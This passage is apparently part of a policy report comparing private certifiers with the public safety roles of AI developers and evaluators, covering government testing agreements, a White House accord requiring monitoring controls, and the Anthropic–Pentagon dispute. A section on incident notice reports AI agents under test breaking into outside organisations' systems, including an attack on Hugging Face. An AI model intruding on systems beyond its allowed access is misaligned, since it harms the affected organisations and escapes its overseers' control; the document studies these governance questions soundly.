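The European Union had regulated these societies since 1994, and it tightened the rules in 2001 and 2009. The European Commission now reassesses each recognized society at least every two years and can fine it up to 5 percent of its relevant turnover. When a ship moves to a new society, the old one must hand over the ship's complete inspection history, which makes it harder for an owner to escape a strict inspector by switching. RINA had taken over the *Erika* from another society in 1998. Under EU rules, a government that has to compensate victims can also recover money from a negligent society, but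 its contract with the society may cap that sum at €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. Victims need another legal basis to sue the society directly.

RINA tried to avoid such a lawsuit after the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. It argued that it shared Panama's immunity because it had acted for Panama, where the ship was registered. IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) points out that the ship's owners had chosen and paid RINA.

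The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in May 2020, subject to the Italian court's check of the facts. Its *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020) explains that acting for a state, on its authority and for a public purpose, does not amount to exercising public power. RINA only checked whether the ship met Panama's requirements, which Panama had kept the right to choose and interpret. If RINA withdrew a certificate, the law, not RINA, stopped the ship from sailing. The ruling let survivors and relatives sue in Italy but did not decide whether RINA had been negligent.

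In the American *Halleck* case, private status protected a nonprofit from constitutional claims. Here it left the firm open to an ordinary negligence claim, because a private firm without public powers has no state immunity.

Other courts have disagreed about how much a society owes to outsiders. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, an appeal court in Bordeaux held the American Bureau of Shipping liable for its classification work, and the society's further appeal failed, according to the CMI Database. An American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the same society in 2012 because Spain had not shown that the society had acted recklessly. International law doesn't settle the difference. According to one ruling in the CMI Database, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves civil liability for pollution to national law.

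### Breast implants and the notified bodies

The EU relies on private certifiers called notified bodies to check many medical devices. To sell a higher-risk device in the EU, a manufacturer must appoint and pay a notified body and obtain its certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system.

In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. The EU directive on medical devices did not clearly require a notified body to arrive unannounced, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's purchasing records.

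Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect such records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's role is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim damages.

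*PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017) describes how national judges had already disagreed about what certifiers owed. The disagreement continued afterwards, when Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 and French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

EU officials acted faster than the judges. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. A regulation that took effect in 2021 made them compulsory, but only once every five years. It also required certifiers to test samples.

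### How UL lost its exclusive position

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical equipment for fire insurers in 1894. In the early 1970s, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) barred employers from using certain equipment unless a recognized laboratory had approved it. Its rules named two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual, and provided no workable way for competitors to qualify.

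A lawsuit, rather than a disaster, exposed this gap. MET Laboratories, a smaller company, sued the Labor Department, and in 1988 OSHA replaced the names of UL and Factory Mutual with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers and employers it serves, inspect production at factories, and have a fair and reasonable system for handling complaints. It must apply to renew its OSHA recognition every five years. OSHA recognized UL and Factory Mutual temporarily, after which those two had to meet the same criteria.

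About twenty laboratories now hold this recognition, and the 1988 duties still apply. UL lost a privilege and gained more explicit duties, but it still has an important advantage because it writes many of the standards its competitors test against.

### Did the duties come from the role or from disasters?

| Certifier | Privilege | What the mandate left open | What exposed the gap | Duty that followed | Did it last? |
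|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agencies | Ratings counted under federal rules | Accuracy, methods and conflicts of interest | Enron (2001) and the mortgage crisis (2007–08) | Inspections, disclosure and liability for errors | Inspections and disclosure did; one form of liability failed at once |
| Boeing | Employees could approve designs for the FAA | How to present new technology in an existing model | Two crashes (2018–19) | Disclosure of critical systems and protection for employees who approve designs | Yes, but reviewers still found room for retaliation |
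| Ship classification societies | Issuing certificates that ships need to trade | How far they answered to outsiders for poor inspections | *Erika* wreck (1999) | EU inspections, fines and transfer of ship records | Yes |
| EU notified bodies | Issuing certificates needed for sale in the EU | Whether to make surprise visits or test products | PIP scandal (2010) | Surprise audits and sample tests | Yes, in a less frequent form |
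| UL | Named in federal workplace rules | How competitors could qualify | A competitor's lawsuit (1980s) | Independence, factory inspections and fair handling of complaints | Yes, for every recognized laboratory |

In four of the five cases, the main duties came after a disaster or a financial collapse. The firms' role also mattered, because it gave lawmakers a reason to single them out. Under the Schmitt ruling, the duty to act on warning signs came from a 1993 directive, issued long before the scandal, and followed from the certifier's purpose of protecting patients. Officials added specific requirements, such as surprise visits, only in response to the scandal. A certifier's role thus seems to create a vague duty early on, and a failure leads officials to spell it out and enforce it.

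These histories only loosely fit the idea of quasi-public drift. The duties were missing or vague at the start, appeared after an identifiable event and outlasted the people involved. But most came in a few large steps, through legislation, and applied to every firm with the same role. This pattern is closer to the East India Company's history than to the Bank of England's slow acceptance of its duty to lend.

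None of the firms lost its role permanently. TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices, RINA still classes ships for EU governments, and the FAA still relies on Boeing's employees. A government that has relied on a certifier for decades may find it cheaper to give it more duties than to build a replacement, as hold-up theory would predict.

The five cases here over-represent famous failures. A certifier that accepted new duties without an accident, or that did careless work but was lucky, would leave few lawsuits or official inquiries to study. The cases therefore can't show how often certifiers fail, and they may exaggerate how often firms take on new duties only after a disaster. A fairer test would follow every firm to which one agency had delegated work. Stein and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing industries for their importance and pace of innovation, but they do not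 measure how well each system works.

### What happened when inspectors stopped depending on the companies they inspected

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about why private inspectors fail. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement that the researchers tested with the board.

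Under the old system, factories chose and paid their auditors, though the rules included seemingly strong safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently never took all the measurements.

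The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
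- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to check 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73 percent of their readings fell just below it. The back-checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit.

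Under the old system, back-checks found 55.7 percent of readings across all pollutants within the limits, while auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23.4 points, or 81 percent, to 5.4 points. Back-checks showed that 44.3 percent of readings broke the limits under the old system, so auditors hid about 65 percent of violations (28.8 ÷ 44.3). Under the new system, 38.5 percent of readings broke the limits, and auditors hid about 14 percent of violations (5.4 ÷ 38.5). The 65 and 14 percent estimates assume that auditors rarely reported violations that did not exist.

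Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. The difference therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors moving to the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. When they capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which doesn't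 show the difference between the two.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because honest reports changed what factories did only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

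The researchers introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so it is unclear which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Randomly assigned auditors might still have taken bribes if nobody had checked their work. Checks alone would still have left auditors with a reason to please future clients. Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

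Regulators, auditors and factory owners in Gujarat already agreed before the study that the old audits were unreliable, so false reports were probably more common there than in better-run systems. This makes the study a less reliable guide to how common lax inspection is, but has much less effect on its evidence that changing who chooses and pays an inspector can reduce lax inspection.

The board approved the reform in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment to environmental audits nationwide. But the national rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lists audits "upon assignment by the project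 proponent" (the company) among an auditor's tasks. The rules also treat unauthorized disclosure of a company's confidential information as misconduct, so auditors have more of a duty to be candid with the government than with the public. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, from Law and Other Things, criticizes the rules for gaps in transparency and in how they divide powers.

The United States came close to a similar reform for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to rate each new asset-backed security. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required a study. The SEC published it in 2012 but did not create the board.

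### Does competition make inspectors stricter or more lenient?

The company under inspection usually chooses the certifier and often prefers an easy pass, so a certifier that refuses to give one may lose the client to a competitor. Competition could instead improve inspection if the product's buyers valued trustworthy certificates and avoided weak ones.

Evidence from credit ratings mostly supports the second account. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less useful for predicting defaults. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that borrowers paid and another that investors paid. The gap between the two agencies' ratings widened when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

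Car inspections show the same pattern on a larger scale. Victor Bennett and three co-authors examined about 28 million emissions tests in New York State and reported in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Gujarat's old audit market, where prices were below the cost of an honest audit, also fits this pattern.

A lack of competition hasn't guaranteed strict inspection either. Three agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, and Boeing had no competitor in approving its own designs. Duflo and colleagues think that a concentrated market can give certifiers a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but they conclude from recent American experience that this incentive is not enough without oversight. They also found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

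The main evidence against the pessimistic view is that opening UL's market to competitors in 1988 did not produce a scandal comparable to PIP. The laboratories test against common standards, OSHA can withdraw its recognition of a laboratory, and insurers and retailers have their own reasons to distrust a weak certificate. This evidence is thin, though, because it doesn't compare accident rates for similar products approved by different laboratories.

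Competition therefore seems most harmful when clients choose their own inspector, gain from leniency, and face little risk that anyone will repeat the test. The Gujarat experiment removed those conditions without creating a monopoly. Factories could no longer replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, but 34 audit firms were still active in the second year, and more of them wanted work under the new system than it could take on.

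## What public safety roles do AI companies and evaluators now hold?

AI developers choose most of the outside organizations that test their models, much as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors before the reform. Governments also test some models, but usually only when a developer agrees to provide them. As of late 2026, the public safety roles of AI firms therefore rest mostly on voluntary arrangements, and the terms of several are not public.

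### What the American testing agreements cover

The US AI Safety Institute, housed within the standards agency NIST, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes a memorandum with each company. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with each company to study how to measure and reduce the models' risks. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

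On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports.

Developers give CAISI unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. CAISI tests the models, sometimes in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations. A Microsoft executive quoted in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* said that CAISI adds technical and national security expertise to the company's own tests.

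The announcement does not include the agreements, so outsiders don't know how much notice a developer must give before it leaves, who controls the test results, or whether a court would enforce any of the promises. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on Euronews, says officials did not disclose which models they had tested or which terms they had changed. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can presumably leave when it likes. A future administration could also close CAISI, because no statute gives it permanent standing.

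The agency's 2024 announcement was mainly about safety research. Its 2026 announcement emphasized national security and international competition in AI, and did not mention British involvement. According to Tom's Hardware, the core work of testing models for risks related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons has stayed much the same.

This renegotiation is weak evidence that the companies are drifting into a quasi-public role. It was prompted by a new administration's priorities rather than by an event that exposed a gap in the earlier agreements, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies' duties grew. But NIST describes the new agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, so the parties apparently left some gaps on purpose.

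### A testing framework that the public cannot read

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, asked more of developers. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer that joins can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order cannot be read as creating a mandatory license, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

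Negotiation can reduce public obligations as well as increase them. The firms had some success in bargaining for a shorter period of government access. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but had not published it by 10 September. The White House instead planned to brief selected companies privately. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join. Secrecy also makes any promise under the framework harder to enforce informally, because customers and lawmakers cannot criticize a developer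 for breaking terms they have never seen.

### Who directs the American testers?

CAISI's position became less clear in the autumn. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

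Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that officials at the center, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials. It is broadly consistent with the October report, but neither shows that anyone in the White House changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

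The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent director. The administration had dismissed one in April within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI was among those calling for the center to receive more support.

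If the government no longer publishes its tests, lawmakers and journalists have to rely more on METR and similar private evaluators, although those groups never agreed to replace a public service. Turnover among officials creates a problem for developers, because a new official may not know what a developer informally agreed with a predecessor and may see no reason to honor the government's half of the deal.

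### The British memoranda

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tested unreleased models before its American counterpart signed any agreements with developers. MeriTalk reported that it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June 2024 release and shared the results with the American institute under an agreement between the two governments.

The British government later signed broader memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), covering economic growth and public services as well as security. The companies agree to share information or do research with the institute, and Google DeepMind's partnership includes shared access to its models and data. The memoranda are not legally binding and do not let the institute block a release.

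Unlike the American agreements, the British memoranda are public, so a member of Parliament can compare what a company promised with what it did, even though nobody can enforce those promises in court. But the documents are too general to settle most disputes. A promise to share information, for example, doesn't specify how soon the company must report a serious incident or whether it must hand over its records.

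### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company accepted four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
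- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the Accord as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The Accord also does not cover every company that has a government testing agreement. Microsoft has one with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the ceremony without signing.

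The Accord includes none of the safeguards that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. The company may pick and pay its auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board instead of a regulator. An independent board committee could still help if managers were hiding a problem from the directors, but much less if the directors also wanted to keep it quiet.

The signatories made their commitments more specific after a meeting with the administration on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, lists the dates the White House announced. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same day. The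 dates let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how good the auditor is.

The government's own duties are less clear. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force must deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. One of its leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

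That commission might give the Accord some indirect legal force. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. A signatory that advertised independent audits but never had any done could face a similar case. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers and that it mattered to their decisions, which would be difficult if few customers had heard of the Accord.

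The Accord also leaves open the possibility of firmer duties: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). If Congress codified them for every large developer, the duties would come from ordinary regulation instead of drift.

### Evaluators who work inside the developers

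An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's, whereas an ordinary evaluator mostly tests a finished model from outside. The idea gained support on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Wider safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun several weeks before mid-September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

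METR's place at Anthropic and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI put these pledges into practice. An embedded evaluator can see internal discussions and unfinished models, so it may notice a risk before release, when the developer can still change its plans. But its position depends heavily on the developer. The Associated Press reports that the companies can limit evaluators' access or drop their evaluations altogether.

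A developer that dismissed METR would attract criticism, especially if METR had just published something unwelcome. But outsiders might not notice if the developer kept METR and reduced its access. A duty to publish the evaluator's terms of access, and any later changes to them, would make such a reduction visible.

An evaluator's roles may also accumulate. A developer could hire METR as the outside auditor the Accord requires, adding to METR's testing and incident work. Lawmakers could then treat METR's audits as the official account of a company's safety. Each addition would seem reasonable, but together they could leave a small nonprofit with the duties of a public inspectorate and no public funding or legal right of access.

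Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the mission of government testers becomes uncertain if the largest companies are encouraged to build internal evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The government could handle classified threats while embedded evaluators examine the company's own safety practices, but neither the Accord nor the May announcement divides the work this way.

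### When a company decides who gets a model

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too capable at cyberattacks for public release. It offered access only to approved organizations and briefed senior officials on what the model could do, Gold reports. According to Jurnalul, OpenAI made its most advanced models available to vetted parts of government and developed a cyber defense model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a small group of institutions.

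Choosing who may use an AI model that can find security weaknesses could reasonably count as a public function, because governments decide who may buy many other dangerous goods, for example by licensing arms exports. An organization that can't get the model might be less able to find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does.

PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The banks must satisfy their supervisor, but AI developers have no obligation to give them access to the best defensive model. If only a few banks had that model, the rest would soon demand equal treatment, as British banks once demanded support from the Bank of England.

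There are two reasons to doubt that developers will end up with a similar duty. British banks had no substitute for Bank of England notes in a panic, but banks today can defend themselves with other models and ordinary security work, and competitors may soon match a restricted model. Serving everyone would also defeat the purpose of restricting the model, since each new user makes misuse or theft more likely. A narrower duty would be more suitable. The developer could publish its access criteria, apply them consistently, and tell organizations why it turned them away.

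The June order could give officials a part in these choices, since participating developers would select their trusted partners with the government. If they disagree, the order does not settle who prevails, but the developer would probably make the final decision because it owns the model and the order transfers no rights over it. Officials could still discourage a refusal by threatening to withdraw contracts, a kind of pressure that featured in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

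### Who should be told when a test goes wrong?

The incidents of 2026 exposed duties that no known contract covered. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Laws on cyber incidents usually put the duty to report on the organization that was attacked, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who will not report anything. When the attacker is a model under test, the developer or evaluator often has the best records and may be the only party that knows what happened. PYMNTS notes that some organizations never noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had entered their systems during tests. These organizations could not have met a duty to report or repaired the damage until somebody told them.

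When an outside evaluator is involved, it is harder to decide who should warn a company that a model has reached its systems. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran tests in which models reached the systems of real companies. In such a test, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator runs the test, and the affected company has no contract with either. Either might expect the other to warn the company, or a confidentiality clause might discourage the evaluator from doing so first. The most practical rule would require whoever discovers the intrusion to tell the affected company at once, and would override any contract that forbids it. The developer and evaluator could settle later who was at fault.

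Some laws require developers to report incidents to regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. Its definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody could fall outside it. Neither rule guarantees that the developer will tell the affected company directly. Negligence law might require a warning if silence would let damage spread, but everyone owes that duty, so it would not make an AI firm quasi-public.

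OpenAI's late notice to Australia raised the same question for governments. A developer may have agreements with the American and British governments but none with other countries its models can reach. Australia belongs to an international network of government AI safety institutes, but the network puts no duties on companies. A British or American official who learned of an incident might pass the warning on, as Britain did with the Claude test results in 2024, if the developer's agreement allowed it. Australia had a strong claim to prompt notice because it needed the information to protect itself, but it is less clear that the claim was a legal one.

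The review by METR and Redwood came later, when the emergency was over and the public wanted an explanation. No law required an independent investigation or gave the two nonprofits a right to OpenAI's records, but lawmakers used their findings within weeks. If OpenAI or another developer has a similar accident and refuses an outside review, the comparison with July 2026 will embarrass it. Of the arrangements described here, this one comes closest to the sequence that contract theory predicts. A specific event exposed the missing duty, and the first response set a precedent. Whether that precedent becomes a settled expectation depends on what happens after the next serious incident.

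### Which advantages come from the state?

AI firms have several advantages that could support a demand for duties in return, but the state grants only some of them.

- *Early access to models.* Evaluators and CAISI receive unreleased models from developers, so this is a private favor. Early access for trusted partners would be partly a privilege once the government helped to choose them.
- *Security clearance.* Only people with clearance can take part in classified testing. A company cannot clear its own staff without the government, so an evaluator with cleared staff has a state-granted advantage over one without.
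- *Official contact status.* NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing and related research. The status belongs to the agency, although developers that already work with CAISI have an easier route to officials.
- *Advance information.* The companies invited to the August briefing could learn the terms of a federal framework that others could not read.
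- *Protection from antitrust law.* A Senate bill would let AI companies share some safety information without that risk. According to Claims Journal, it had become part of the annual defense bill by September 2026, though OpenAI said it could cooperate with its rivals without a waiver.

None of these gives a company legal exclusivity like the Bank of England's. No statute makes METR the only permitted incident investigator or stops a new company from building advanced models. The leading firms' advantage is mostly scarcity, since few organizations can afford to train such models and few evaluators have the skill and reputation to judge them.

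Scarcity can create dependence just as a monopoly can, as the Chicago grain warehouses showed. But if a scarce firm holds no state privilege, officials have nothing to withdraw when it refuses a new duty. They have to pass a law, attach conditions to a contract or persuade the firm. Scarcity may also disappear as competitors learn to do the same work, whereas a legal monopoly lasts until it is repealed.

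Security clearance is the most likely way for one of a few evaluators to become the only one. Suppose the government required every model above some level of cyber capability to pass a classified test and cleared only one private evaluator to run it. Rivals could not do the work, even though no law gave that evaluator a monopoly. Developers would then have a strong case that the evaluator owed them even-handed treatment and a fair way to contest a result. The government could avoid the problem by opening clearance to any evaluator that met published criteria, much as OSHA opened product testing to other qualified labs when it stopped naming UL in its rules.

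### Which duties are legally binding?

The table shows which of the five kinds of public obligation are promised or expected in each arrangement. "Promised" means the firm has made a commitment, publicly or in an agreement. "Expected" means the firm has made no commitment, but outsiders rely on the practice or have good reason to demand it. A dash means the public record shows neither. The "expected" marks are judgments.

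| Arrangement | Continuity of service | Even-handed treatment | Disclosure | Fair procedure | Public need before profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (developers) | Expected | — | Promised, to the government | — | — |
| June 2026 framework (developers that join) | — | Expected, when choosing partners | Promised, to the government | — | Promised, as early government access |
| UK memoranda (developers) | Expected | — | Promised, to the government | — | — |
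| White House Accord (developers) | — | — | Promised, to the company's board | — | — |
| Embedded evaluation (evaluators) | Expected | Expected | Promised, in part | Promised, in part, through rules on redactions | — |
| Restricted release (developers) | Expected | Expected | — | Expected | Expected |
| Incident reviews (METR and Redwood) | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | — |
| Notice of incidents (developers) | — | — | Legally binding for some serious incidents; otherwise expected | — | — |

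The only legally binding entry comes from general laws on AI developers, not from any special role. Unpublished terms could change some of the other entries, since part of a CAISI agreement might be an enforceable contract. Even then, probably only the government could enforce it.

Disclosure is the most common promise, but the audience varies. CAISI can receive a model's test results without publishing them, and a board committee can read an audit that neither CAISI nor the public sees. A company could therefore keep all its promises without informing the people its models might harm.

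## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about who sets the terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to drop the company and telling defense contractors to stop doing business with it. AI developers' promises to governments are mostly voluntary, and this dispute is the best evidence so far of what can happen to a developer that refuses a government's terms.

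### What the contract settled and what it left open

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the terms is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The facts it sets out were mostly undisputed.

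The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it had delivered the finished model, it could not see what officials asked, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use.

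The policy listed forbidden uses and left the rest to the military, so the Pentagon already had most of the power to decide matters the contract didn't cover. The contract explicitly included the two prohibitions, so the later dispute was mainly about changing its terms rather than filling a gap in them.

Those terms had gaps, and the public record does not show who would decide whether a program counted as mass surveillance or how the military could obtain an exception in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage limits. A clause stating who could grant an exception, and how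 quickly, might have prevented this part of the dispute.

### From a contract demand to a blacklist

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon project, officials pressed Anthropic for wider use of the model and told it to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy when he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language.

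Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to mass surveillance partly on legal grounds, because he thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

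The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

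### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

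Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case before her went ahead. The appeals court refused to do the same on 8 April. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the court did think Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

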